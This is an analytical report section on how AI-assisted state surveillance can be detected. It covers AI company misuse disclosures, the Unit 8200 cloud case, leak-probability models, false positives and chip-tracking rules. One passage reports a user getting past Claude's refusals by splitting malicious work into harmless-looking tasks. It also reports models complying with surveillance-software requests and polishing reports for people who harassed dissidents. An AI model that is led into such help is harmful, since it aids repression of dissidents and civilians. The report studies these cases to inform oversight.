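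More than three years earlier, *When your “friends” spy on you* (Rueckert, 2023) described a confidential S2T brochure that the journalism network Forbidden Stories found in leaked Colombian military files. Anthropic says the products in the brochure closely match what the account was doing.

A company's sales brochure may exaggerate. Account records show that somebody is building a system, but they may not identify which company, since many might want to sort social media posts by politics and location. When the activity matches a particular company's brochure, that company is more likely to be involved and the brochure is more likely to describe a real product.

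The two sources aren't completely independent, however. The brochure's contents had been public since 2023, so a competitor could have copied the idea, and Anthropic's investigators may have had the brochure in mind when they interpreted the account. A match on an unusual detail that Forbidden Stories had never published would be more convincing.

The brochure also describes fake accounts that infiltrate private WhatsApp and Telegram groups, copy the lists of members and then try to hack the members' devices. Anthropic, which caught the system at the pilot stage, found more than 255 fake accounts that the user seemed to be preparing, but no evidence that anyone had taken these later steps against real people. The brochure helps to explain what the fake accounts were probably for, but it can't show that S2T used them.

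### Users who wanted help with their paperwork

The users who revealed the most to OpenAI often wanted ChatGPT's help with a proposal or report, rather than with surveillance itself. The document described work that they or their colleagues were doing with other tools.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes a user who wanted promotional material and project plans for a social media "probe". The tool would supposedly scan X, Facebook, YouTube and other sites for political, ethnic and religious content on behalf of a government client. Another user, probably connected to a government body, asked for help with a proposal to compare transport bookings with police records and give early warning when people classed as "Uyghur-related" and high-risk were travelling.

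OpenAI couldn't confirm that anyone had built or used either system. The travel system is at least plausible, since the Golden Shield was already alerting police when blacklisted petitioners bought tickets to Beijing. OpenAI calls these cases a "limited snapshot" and thinks they involved individuals rather than institutions that had adopted ChatGPT on a large scale.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement. In mid-October 2025, the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user asked it to polish a progress report clearly about the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT.

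The progress report listed hashtags the campaign had launched. OpenAI's investigators found one of them on X, Pixiv and Blogspot from late October, alongside cartoons on the same themes as the plan. The hashtag was in slightly unnatural Japanese, and later posts used a more idiomatic version with the same pictures. Unconnected people are unlikely to have invented the same awkward phrase in the same month, so the match is strong evidence that the user knew about a real operation.

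The same user edited reports on "cyber special operations", mostly against Chinese dissidents. According to one report, operators had spread a fake obituary and photographs of a gravestone to make people believe that the activist Jie Lijian had died. Voice of America had reported such a hoax in October 2023. This match is weaker evidence than the hashtag because the hoax had been public for years, and an official could have claimed credit for somebody else's work.

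Another report described a website called the "pro-Japan exhibition hall" that published personal information about more than 20 dissidents. In 2024, OpenAI had found a site with that exact phrase in its logo and linked it to a Chinese influence operation.

The most serious claims were the hardest to check. The user said that Chinese operators had posed as American immigration officials to warn a dissident who apparently lived in the United States, that police in China had arrested and questioned a young woman over a suspected pro-Taiwan post, and that officers had put up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives. OpenAI writes that it can't prove or disprove all the claims, partly because they concern events offline. A local rights group might recognise one of these incidents, but the published accounts don't name the victims.

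Some of the reports are more believable because they include failures. According to one, the user's unit had made more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, but fewer than 150 of them received over 300 shares or comments. An official trying to impress a superior would probably have left out the low engagement. According to the reports, there were also 300 operators in the user's province and experiments with DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that people can run locally. OpenAI learned of this use of local models only because an official wanted help writing the reports.

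OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a case with less evidence. One group of users asked for risk assessments of protests, petitioning and crowd movements in Shanghai, in terms that Chinese police use. They also asked for a concept for a system that would collect "harmful" posts by "key persons", download their videos and send alerts. ChatGPT gave general advice on storing data but not on collecting it. OpenAI couldn't establish where the users worked. Their vocabulary is only weak evidence that they worked for the police, since a company bidding for a police contract would use the same words.

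### What Microsoft could see of Unit 8200

Companies that rent out storage and computing power may know much less about their customers' work than Anthropic and OpenAI did in these cases. Microsoft (2025) announced in May that it had interviewed dozens of employees, examined documents and found no evidence that Israel's defence ministry had used Microsoft technology to harm people in Gaza. The company added that it couldn't see what customers did on their own servers, or what the ministry did with other cloud companies.

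On 6 August the Guardian and two Israeli partners published a different account. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* drew on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources from the company and Israeli intelligence. It reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, had stored recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. The unit's own servers had only had room for the calls of tens of thousands of suspects. Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the recordings to plan air strikes in Gaza. Another described searching the recordings for an excuse to arrest someone in the West Bank when there wasn't a good enough reason.

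Microsoft then hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. On 25 September Brad Smith, the company's president, told employees that Microsoft had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's story and had withdrawn some storage and AI services from a unit of the ministry. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith (2025) wrote that investigators had looked only at Microsoft's own business records, such as accounts, emails and internal documents, and hadn't opened the customer's files. He acknowledged that the Guardian had sources outside Microsoft with information the company couldn't access.

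The business records showed that the ministry was using AI services, as well as storage in the Netherlands. This contradicts the Israeli military's statement, made after the investigation appeared, that Microsoft was not working with it on storing or processing data. The leaked documents suggested that the military had 11,500 terabytes in the Netherlands, enough for roughly 200 million hours of audio. But they didn't show how much of this belonged to Unit 8200, and the amount of storage doesn't show what is in the files. The evidence that the files contained intercepted calls, and that officers used those calls against people, still comes mainly from the journalists' sources.

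Those sources are fairly strong because they include people from both organisations and fit the company's records. The disagreement is mostly about what Microsoft knew. An internal document described daily contact between its engineers and the unit, and one intelligence source said it was "pretty clear" to the company's Israeli managers what the audio files were. Microsoft says it didn't know the unit was using its services to surveil civilians.

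Most of the evidence may have been moved by the time Microsoft acted. Unit 8200 apparently moved the calls out of the Netherlands within days of the August story, and intelligence sources said it planned to put them on Amazon's cloud, according to the Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*. Amazon didn't respond to a request for comment. It also didn't acknowledge a request for information from the EFF, an American digital-rights group.

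Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* reports that Covington's findings didn't change after September. The company promised stricter checks before it signs national security contracts, and gave employees an anonymous way to report concerns. Anonymous reporting might reveal a similar case earlier, because the engineers who help a customer set up a system often know more about it than the accounts department. The document is short and contains few facts about Unit 8200 that were not already public.

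This case differs from those at Anthropic and OpenAI mainly in what the companies allowed themselves to read. Microsoft had the files on its servers but had promised customers not to open them in this kind of investigation. That promise protects hospitals, law firms and rights groups as well as armies. Microsoft also sold AI services to the Israeli ministry, so a company that hosts a model won't necessarily read the prompts. A security agency with a large contract and strict privacy terms could be much harder to detect than a police officer with an ordinary account.

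### Why outsiders can't check most of this

Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable or new, and says they aren't typical misuse. Nobody can therefore use them to estimate how many governments use Claude for repression, or whether that number is rising. A company that hired more investigators would find more cases even if nothing else changed.

The choice of countries may also be misleading. None of the surveillance cases involves an American or European agency. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in Iran or China, so any use from either country breaks its rules and gives investigators an extra reason to look. Companies also have commercial interests. OpenAI's June 2026 report is mostly about campaigns that criticised American data centres and OpenAI itself. OpenAI had more reason to publicise these campaigns, which may well have been real, than to publicise misuse by an important customer.

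Outsiders can check some details, such as the hashtags in the Takaichi case, but they can't read the conversations. When the SHARE Foundation finds spyware, Citizen Lab or Amnesty can examine the same data and disagree. Nobody outside Anthropic can do this in the cases of the ten Chinese citizens or Lakana 360, so readers have to trust the company's judgement as well as its honesty. The EFF says that it, Amnesty and other groups wrote to Microsoft in May 2026 asking the company to publish its findings. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties has complained about the stored calls to Ireland's data protection regulator, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, and the regulator can demand documents that journalists can't.

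Anthropic says it shares information with authorities and other companies where appropriate, but it doesn't mention warning any of the people under surveillance, so they may learn nothing.

Safeguards also worked unevenly. Claude refused the Iranian units' explicit requests for profiling and propaganda but complied with many of their requests for surveillance software. Another Iranian user was trying to infect people's devices through fake pages for anti-censorship tools. Claude refused nine of this user's ten openly malicious requests, but the user had more success by splitting the work into small, harmless-looking tasks. This tactic probably makes investigation harder too, because a request to fix a web form reveals little about its purpose. The published cases probably overrepresent careless users, especially those who named their employer or uploaded an official template.

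Banning an account doesn't necessarily stop the surveillance. Anthropic banned the consultant in Mali, which ended Claude's work on Lakana 360, but the software could keep operating because it ran on a local model. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Axios that some users had moved to open-source models when the company's safeguards or bans became too inconvenient.

A ban can also cut off a useful source of evidence. If OpenAI had banned the Chinese user as soon as they asked for a plan against Takaichi, it would not have seen the progress report two weeks later. But leaving the account open also meant that ChatGPT went on editing reports for people who were harassing dissidents.

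## Which traces fade when AI does the work

A government that replaces staff with software has fewer people to recruit, pay and keep quiet. Anthropic described a case in Mali and a Chinese religious-affairs case, and in each case it found one person doing a team's work. But some traces never depended on the number of staff, and automation creates new ones. The verdicts in this table are based mostly on evidence from China, so they may not hold elsewhere.

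| Trace | How automation could weaken it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and recruitment | Software reads, sorts and writes reports | Fades for desk work, persists for street work |
| Insiders who talk | Fewer people know the secret | Fades |
| Budgets | Agencies spend less on wages | Unknown |
| Tenders | A free local model needs no contract | Fades for software, persists for equipment |
| Vendor sales | Agencies build their own tools | Persists for now |
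| Deleted posts | Software blocks a post before anyone sees it | Fades |
| Arrests | Police warn or obstruct people instead | Unknown |
| Protests | Police reach the organisers first | Fades in China, unknown elsewhere |

### Staff and recruitment

At its peak the Stasi, East Germany's security service, had more than 90,000 employees and nearly 170,000 informers. An organisation of that size is hard to hide, and Chinese local governments don't try to hide their equivalent. *Under Watchful Eyes* (Guo, 2024) lists nine kinds of surveillance job that they advertise on their websites. A "key population correction officer", for example, oversees people whom the authorities consider a threat to stability, such as former prisoners and people who have protested.

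Guo also interviewed some of these workers. Many neighbourhoods score them out of ten each month, and losing points can lower their pay. A worker loses one point for failing to visit the "key population" regularly, and between two and five for failing to settle complaints and prevent collective action. Outsiders can learn from these scoring rules what the state wants its workers to prevent, but only because there are workers to interview.

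AI can replace desk workers more easily than these street-level ones. Ryan and colleagues expect better models to reduce the need for human censors, although Chinese platforms still hire people to interpret satire and coded speech and to review posts in Uyghur and Tibetan. In *China’s AI-Empowered Censorship*, the Hong Kong activist Nathan Law (2026) explains why this need might last. The more a state represses dissent, the fewer examples of it there are to train a model on, and people keep inventing new puns and euphemisms. This is probably less of a problem for current language models, because a censor can explain a new code word to one in a sentence, though somebody still has to notice the word first.

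On the street, software seems to be making human agents work harder rather than replacing them. Before Chinese cities began tracking grid workers through phones and body cameras, superiors had little way of knowing whether they patrolled or reported honestly. Many avoided the work because it is tedious and sometimes risky. Han Zhang's team found a statistically significant fall in protests after cities introduced this monitoring, according to the Population Studies and Training Center. The center's summary doesn't give the size of the fall or explain how the team ruled out other causes, such as a wider security campaign in the same cities.

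Zhang argues that monitoring grid workers and monitoring citizens each reduce protest independently, and that governments like monitoring workers because it is cheaper and the public objects less. If so, the state could increase its control without changing the number of grid workers, and a watchdog that counted job advertisements would not detect the increase.

Other evidence also suggests that people remain important. In Parete (2024), *China's Sentinel State*, the political scientist Minxin Pei describes advanced technology as only one part of a system that relies heavily on manpower. Beraja and colleagues found that police forces shifted recruitment towards desk jobs after buying facial recognition, but their data end in 2019, before language models could do much of that desk work.

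### Insiders who talk

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, devised a simple model of how long a group can keep a secret. The aim was to show that somebody would soon have exposed a really large conspiracy, such as a faked Moon landing. For a group of constant size, the model is

L = 1 − exp(−t[1 − (1 − p)^N])

where

- L is the probability that somebody in the group has exposed the secret by year t;
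- N is the number of people who know it;
- p is the probability that any one of them exposes it in a given year.

When pN is small, this is close to 1 − exp(−pNt). Grimes's lowest estimate of p is about four in a million. At that rate, a secret known to 10,000 people would have a 33% chance of coming out over ten years (pNt = 0.4). If software reduced the group to 100 people, the chance would be 0.4%.

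The estimate of p is very uncertain. Grimes based it on PRISM, an internet surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA) that had run for about six years when Edward Snowden exposed it in 2013. He assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by then, and that all 30,000 NSA employees knew the secret. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that an agency's total staff is a poor guide to how many people knew. If only 300 people had known about PRISM, p would be about 0.0004. A group of 100 would then have a 33% chance of exposure over ten years, the same as a group of 10,000 under Grimes's estimate.

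Grimes's other two cases give very different rates, so they don't settle the matter. The Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated, gives almost the same rate as PRISM. An FBI scandal over misleading forensic evidence gives a rate sixty times higher. At that rate, a secret kept by 100 people would have about a 22% chance of exposure over ten years.

Hagen also points out that all three secrets came out, and nobody can count the ones that didn't. Leaving out the secrets that were kept makes people seem worse at keeping them than they are. Grimes acknowledges this possible bias and thinks that the generous estimates of N more than make up for it, but neither side can show whether they do.

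The comparison between large and small groups is more reliable than either percentage. If each member is equally likely to leak, a group one hundredth the size should produce one hundredth as many leaks. The people who remain may also be less likely to talk. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* discusses the philosopher Charles Pigden's idea that we should expect defectors when defecting has few drawbacks and large rewards. An agency that keeps only 100 of its 10,000 staff can choose the most loyal, pay them well and watch them closely.

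However, the other 9,900 people still know what the agency did before they left. The 2016 paper applied a shrinking group's final size to the whole period, so the calculated chance that a secret had already come out could fall over time. A reader posting as nmrqip (2016) explained this error in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) instead adds up the risk as the group changes.

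Suppose an agency has 10,000 staff for five years and 100 for the next five. The old method gives a 0.4% chance of exposure over the decade because it ignores the first five years. The corrected method gives 18%, even if nobody talks after leaving. If former staff are as likely to talk as current ones, the chance is 33% again, although former staff can only reveal what happened while they worked there.

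The model also covers only insiders. Hackers who break into a server don't need an unhappy employee, as the theft of the Mexican army's emails showed. Their chances depend on how well the agency protects its computers, and automation may move more of the agency's work onto them. One person running an automated office may also have access to files that an older agency would have divided among many departments, so leaks from inside would be rarer but could reveal more.

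A lone source is also harder to check. Hagen notes that confessions often fail to convince experts or the press that a conspiracy took place. The journalist who reported on Lavender, the Israeli military's targeting system, could compare the accounts of six intelligence officers. That would be impossible if the system had only one operator.

### Budgets, tenders and sales

Automation should reduce spending on wages, but a watchdog is unlikely to notice this in a national budget. China doesn't publish all of its security spending. Law cites an estimate by a Taiwanese defence institute that the undisclosed cost of "stability maintenance" in 2019 was 1,331.7 billion yuan ($198.5 billion), more than the official military budget. If software allowed the authorities to dismiss 10,000 people who each cost 100,000 yuan a year, they would save a billion yuan, or less than 0.1% of the estimated total.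 Law considers it unclear whether AI has reduced the overall cost.

Tenders are more informative, but mainly about equipment, since police can use free language models. China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026) found several Chinese models, including DeepSeek, in proposals for predicting unrest. In a patent, a Shenzhen company proposed using Meta's Llama, another free model, to monitor social media for "negative sentiment". The patent is mainly about natural disasters and city infrastructure, but the same design could monitor political unrest.

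Sales of censorship software are still easy to find. Chinese law makes internet companies censor their own users, which creates a market among firms too small to develop the software themselves. Ryan and colleagues describe products from Tencent and Baidu that check text, images, audio and video. Both companies need customers, so they advertise what their software can do. Baidu also offers a version that clients can install on their own servers, which appeals to state bodies that want to keep their data in-house.

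AI that writes software could shrink this market, because a small firm or police bureau could build a tool instead of buying one. The case of the consultant in Mali shows that this is possible for a large surveillance system, but one case can't show that it is common. Many agencies will also still want a supplier to call when something breaks.

### Deleted posts

In September 2025, microphones at a military parade in Beijing picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. Law describes a WeChat user who sent a colleague a joke about the conversation. The message appeared in the desktop version of the app but disappeared from the user's phone, and the colleague never received it. Another user then tested the same phrase and got the same result.

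When human censors delete a post, other people may already have seen or copied it. Software can check a message and block it before delivery, so the sender may be the only person who saw it, and may not know it never arrived. Baidu's software can also keep posts out of feeds and search results or slow their spread, according to Ryan and colleagues. A user whose post gets three views can't easily tell whether software suppressed it or nobody was interested.

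Some deletions remain visible. China Digital Times, a website that archives censored Chinese posts, was still summarising them for April 2026, according to HRIC's *Digital Rights Report* (2026). That month's most censored topics included anger at an article by the Ministry of State Security blaming foreign organisations for promoting "lying flat", or opting out of the pressure to work hard. But the archive can include a post only if somebody copies it before it is deleted. A fall in the number of archived posts could therefore mean less censorship or faster censorship.

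Watchdogs can replace some of this evidence with tests, as the second WeChat user did. They could send the same phrases between accounts every day and record which ones arrive. This would show which phrases the system blocks, but not how many people tried to send them. The people running the accounts may also face some risk if they are in China.

### Arrests and protests

Even if better technology leads to fewer confrontations, as in Dragu and Lupu's model, arrests won't necessarily fall immediately. In Xu's study, political detentions rose in Chinese counties with new cameras before returning to normal. Police could use AI to find more people to arrest, which would raise the arrest count, or to find people early enough that a warning or a blocked train ticket is sufficient, which would lower it.

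The evidence on protests is clearer, at least for China. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption* found fewer protests in cities with more facial recognition, and Zhang's grid-worker study points the same way. But software that blocks posts about protests could also reduce the number of protests that outsiders record.

Surveillance may also frighten people less over time. In *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, Chen and Zhan (2025) used two pilot surveillance projects in China that happened to coincide with national surveys. People followed everyday rules more closely under surveillance, but the effect weakened as they got used to being watched and reconsidered the risk of disobeying. Obeying everyday rules is very different from staying away from a protest, so the study is only indirect evidence about dissent.

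Iran shows that prevention can fail on an enormous scale. After the protests that began in 2022, the government installed AI cameras to detect women who broke the dress code. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) reports that millions of people nevertheless joined protests in all 31 provinces in January 2026. Once prevention had failed, the government fell back on highly visible violence, using live ammunition and foreign militias to put the protests down. The death toll may have exceeded 30,000. However, cameras meant for enforcing a dress code are a poor test of software designed to find organisers.

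### The problem of false positives

Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that AI will never give governments precise control over a whole population. A system that predicts who is dangerous has to flag people above some threshold of risk, and lowering that threshold catches more opponents but also more innocent people. They call this tradeoff "the autocrat's calibration dilemma".

Suppose software scans 10 million people, of whom 1,000 are organising opposition. It detects 95% of the organisers and wrongly flags 1% of everybody else. It will flag 950 organisers and about 100,000 other people, so fewer than 1% of the people flagged will be organisers. If a higher threshold cut detection to 60% and false positives to 0.01%, the software would flag 600 organisers and about 1,000 others, but it would miss 400 organisers instead of 50.

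According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, better AI can't remove this dilemma because active dissidents will always be rare and people will change their behaviour once they learn what the software looks for. Officials also distort the data, since they have a reason to suppress alerts when their superiors want stability and to exaggerate them when their superiors want vigilance.

They are right that some trade-off will remain, but it can become much smaller. Suppose a language model read the files of everyone flagged in the first example, with the same error rates as the first system but unrelated mistakes. It would leave about 900 organisers and 1,000 other people flagged. In practice the two systems would probably rely on some of the same records and share some mistakes, so the second list would be less accurate than this.

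Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that a similar idea, having humans check the files, would create a bottleneck. At ten minutes a file, the first list would take nearly 17,000 hours to check, or about a year's work for nine officers. A large police force could manage this once, but not every day. A language model could check the files much faster.

Police can also scan a smaller group instead of everyone. At the same 1% error rate, a search of 5,000 members of activist groups would wrongly flag at most 50 people. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is more dependable when the state already has a suspect. Police know many organisers before they plan anything, so this applies to a lot of preventive repression.

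Some governments may not mind false positives much. Officials in Aksu sent people to camps because they were related to someone under suspicion. If a government wants to frighten a whole community, punishing innocent people can help.

### When wrongful flags come to light

During the pandemic, Chinese health apps gave people a green, yellow or red code that determined where they could go. In 2022 depositors in Henan province were trying to recover money from rural banks after a corruption scandal. Local officials reportedly turned their codes red to stop them travelling to a protest.

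Anastasopoulos and Lian treat this as political manipulation of the system rather than a prediction error, but it also shows what makes a wrongful flag visible. The depositors could see the red code on their phones and feel its effect at once. Their banks were an obvious link between them, so they could compare experiences and work out why they had been flagged.

Quieter penalties give people much less to compare. Suppose a bank normally refuses 20% of loan applications, and the government secretly tells it to refuse everyone on a list containing 1% of applicants. The overall refusal rate would rise to 20.8%, which could easily be an ordinary fluctuation, and each person on the list would look like any other rejected applicant. If police detained 1% of the population instead, someone who knew 150 people would know one or two of the detainees on average.

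Some people may already face penalties of this kind. Harrison and Wisniak (2026) report in *How AI is Powering Transnational Repression* that campaign groups in exile have trouble getting financial services when automated systems rate them as suspicious. But a refused account is weak evidence of repression, because a bank's own anti-money-laundering rules could have the same effect without any government's involvement. Harrison and Wisniak add that victims often face serious risks if they report what happened to them.

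A watchdog would have a better chance of finding a quiet penalty if it could compare similar people. It might ask members of a banned group and their neighbours to record every loan, ticket and permit they were refused over a year. It would need to choose participants before knowing who had been refused. Otherwise people with complaints would be more likely to join, and the penalty would seem more common than it was.

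Changes over time may also help with detection. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe "threshold whiplash", in which authorities tighten controls at sensitive moments and then suddenly relax them. If refusals rose before a political anniversary and fell the following week, politics would be a likely explanation. Their main example, China's abrupt relaxation of its Covid rules in December 2022, is less convincing as evidence about AI because people had protested against lockdowns as well as health codes, and the economy was under strain.

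### Records that automation creates

Anyone can read a patent. China Media Project describes one from a university in Chongqing for detecting risky petitioners. Sensors where petitioners meet officials would detect signs of strong emotion. The system would also rate people as high risk if they had posted inflammatory comments more than three times in a month, had lacked steady work for over a year or had reportedly stayed indoors for at least seven days. Human Rights Watch had to reverse-engineer a police app to find similar rules in Xinjiang. But a patent shows only what an inventor proposed, and China Media Project says it is unclear whether all such systems will come into use.

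Outsiders can also test AI products that the public can use. Ryan and colleagues gave Chinese language models 200 politically sensitive images to see how the models censored them. Outsiders can't test a police force's private model this way unless somebody leaks a copy.

The Chinese government requires some records for its own purposes. Since March 2022, major platforms whose recommendation systems can influence public opinion have had to file details of their algorithms with the internet regulator and update the filings when the systems change. The regulator publicised a first batch in August 2022, including filings from Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The full assessments would be more useful to a watchdog than the public list, but even they might contain little about software that police run themselves.

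Companies' internal logs could reveal far more, including what a system blocked, when and why, even if the sender never noticed. Baidu claims that one of its platforms records every censorship decision and the rule applied, and Tencent's software keeps detailed audit logs. But normally only the company, its clients and the authorities can read these logs.

Prosecutors in Shanghai who disagree with an AI model's recommendation to prosecute must explain why and submit an approval form, according to Ryan and colleagues. These forms are unusually valuable because they could show how often people overrule the software, which nobody could learn from the list of detainees in Aksu. Defendants are unlikely to see the forms. Under another AI system in Shanghai, prosecutors told defendants the final recommendation but withheld information about the data, the model and its accuracy.

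AI systems also leave prompts, manuals and software repositories. An agency that uses a local model holds the only copy of its prompts, if it keeps them at all. Manuals are easier to leak because officials have to share them, as the Chinese state security bureau did with its guide to using Claude. Outsiders usually need a leak or a hack to see a repository, as with the Geedge firewall.

An exposed database is one that its owner has put on the internet by mistake, with no password or a badly configured one. Anyone who finds the address may be able to read it until the owner notices. When a system joins police, travel and telephone records, one such mistake exposes more information. Security researchers find these databases by scanning the internet, but they can't choose which agency will make the mistake, and downloading the data may be illegal or expose the people in it to further harm.

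Even a complete log may not settle who was responsible. Harrison and Wisniak warn that governments could blame an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision, for acting on its own. Governments could also claim that an outsider manipulated the agent through prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that the model reads). A record of the agent's actions wouldn't disprove either excuse, so a watchdog would also need the instructions that officials gave the agent.

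## What records of computing power could reveal

An agency that runs a free local model may have no software contract and leave no prompts on anyone else's server, but it still needs chips. Researchers have proposed tracking who has AI chips and what the chips are used for, and the United States put part of this into law in November 2026. The proposals were meant to help governments oversee the companies that train the most powerful models, and the law is meant to limit China's access to American chips. Whether these records could also expose repression depends largely on how much computing power surveillance needs.

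### Where the idea came from

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) argues that compute can help governments see who is developing AI, influence who gets to develop it, and enforce rules, for instance by withholding compute from violators. Watchdogs would benefit mainly from seeing who is developing AI. Training a leading model takes thousands of expensive chips, which are much harder to hide than a computer program.

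Many AI developers rent their chips from cloud companies. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government make these companies check who their customers are, much as banks must when someone opens an account. Cloud companies would also keep records and report high-risk customers. The scheme would apply only above a certain amount of compute, to avoid burdening customers who aren't working on the most advanced AI. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim and colleagues, 2024) examined three things a cloud company could do: verify a customer's identity, classify the type of work, and measure how much compute it uses.

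Both proposals focus on the most advanced models. A police force that uses an ordinary model to read text messages would probably fall below the threshold.

### What each record would contain

A chip registry would list each chip's owner and location and update the entry after every sale. It would be more useful than customs data, which record a shipment at the border but not what happens to it next. An entry showing that an interior ministry owned 500 AI chips would be good evidence of the ministry's AI capability. However, the registry would depend on owners reporting their sales, so it would miss sales by smugglers.

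Location checks could test whether the registry is right. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* recommended combining a central registry with a method based on delay. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key and returns it, and the server measures how long this takes. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so

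d ≤ 200 × t / 2 = 100t

where

- d is the distance between the server and the chip, in kilometres;
- t is the time between question and answer, in milliseconds.

An answer within 5 milliseconds therefore means the chip is no more than 500 kilometres away. Suppose a company says its chip is in Singapore when it is in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away. The chip would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore, so it would fail a test that allowed only 5. A smuggler can delay an answer but can't speed it up, although one who extracted the secret key could answer from another device in Singapore. The method is less precise than GPS. It can show roughly which country a chip is in, but not whether it is in a hospital or a police headquarters on the next street.

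*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 assessment by CSET, a research group at Georgetown University, favours location checks of this type, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. It found that the checks would generate leads and make smuggling more expensive, at a feasible cost, but that they have significant shortcomings that have received too little attention.

Identity checks would record who rents compute. A cloud company might ask for company registration papers and payment details, and try to find out who ultimately owns the customer. It could also report any workload above a set size, which it can estimate from the number of chips, their speed and how long they run. A customer could stay below that size by dividing a job among several providers, so a regulator would need to combine their reports.

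Classification means working out what type of job a customer is running without reading the data. A cloud company can see how many chips the customer uses, how busy they are and how much data passes between them. When a large model is trained, many chips exchange data in a regular rhythm for weeks. Inference for a chatbot rises and falls with the number of people using it. A police force that processed each day's messages overnight would produce a steadier pattern, but so would a bank sorting customer complaints in the same way.

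A chip could count its own operations and sign the total with its secret key. Anyone with the matching public key could detect any change to the record. The chip might also sign a fingerprint of the model it had run, which an inspector could compare with the fingerprints of published models, but the fingerprint would change if the agency adjusted the model's weights even slightly. The signed records might also be incomplete, because the chip's owner could withhold some of them or use another chip that doesn't make any.

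Registries and location checks provide evidence of capability, and the other records provide some evidence of use. None would contain the names of people under surveillance, so a watchdog would still need other evidence about targets and harm.

### The law and the technology in late 2026

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, decided in 2009 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export. It reaffirmed that decision in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese company that couldn't buy an American chip could therefore rent one in another country.

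ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, gained access to more than 2,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in a Norwegian data centre through Spring, a subsidiary in Singapore that signed a contract with the British cloud company Nscale (Morales, 2026, *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*). Spring provided 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025, but Nscale's filings for its planned American share sale didn't directly mention ByteDance. An outsider who read them would have learned that Nscale had a large customer in Singapore, but not that a Chinese company was using the chips.

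A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts such arrangements. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using remote computing to get round existing restrictions. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide "significant" compute to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule also covers customers based elsewhere, such as in Singapore, if their ultimate parent company is based in one of these places. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. Data centres that already provide significant compute to such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

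"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. TechPowerUp's *U.S. Cracks Down on China Renting AI GPUs Through Overseas Data Centers* puts the limit at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips or 330 of the newer B200s. ByteDance's 2,000 B200s were about six times the limit.

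A rule now gives data centres a strong reason to find out who really owns their largest customers, and an investigator might later obtain the records. But the rule depends mainly on the customer's home country and the amount of compute, not on what the customer does with it. A Chinese police contractor could rent 700 H100s without triggering the rule, and a government outside the listed countries could rent any number.

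Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose which videos to show people, are exempt. But software that ranks videos for viewers may run much the same calculations as software that ranks residents for police, so a cloud company would need to know what the software is for to apply even this exemption.

The United States may create a registry of exported AI chips. On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The act would require the Commerce Department to write rules for tracking where exported AI chips are or for checking owners' inventories of them. In June, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) proposed a version that would let the department keep a record of every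 exported chip's location and current user.

The department could also choose not to keep this record. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) thinks the record should be compulsory and objects that the act calls for "periodic" rather than random inspections, which would give owners time to move their chips. Rehman has no legal training and was commenting on the March version, but the June text also has both weaknesses.

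The June text also doesn't apply to chips in the United States, or to chips not designed or marketed for AI data centres. The second exception would cover the gaming cards that the Yanqi school in Xinjiang listed in its order for a surveillance system. A registry would also have missed any American agency that used AI within the United States.

The chip industry has disagreed about whether location checks would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the act, said that representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, had told him privately that the company could meet them. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report by MIT Technology Review, adds that Foster had nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not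 respond to requests for comment.

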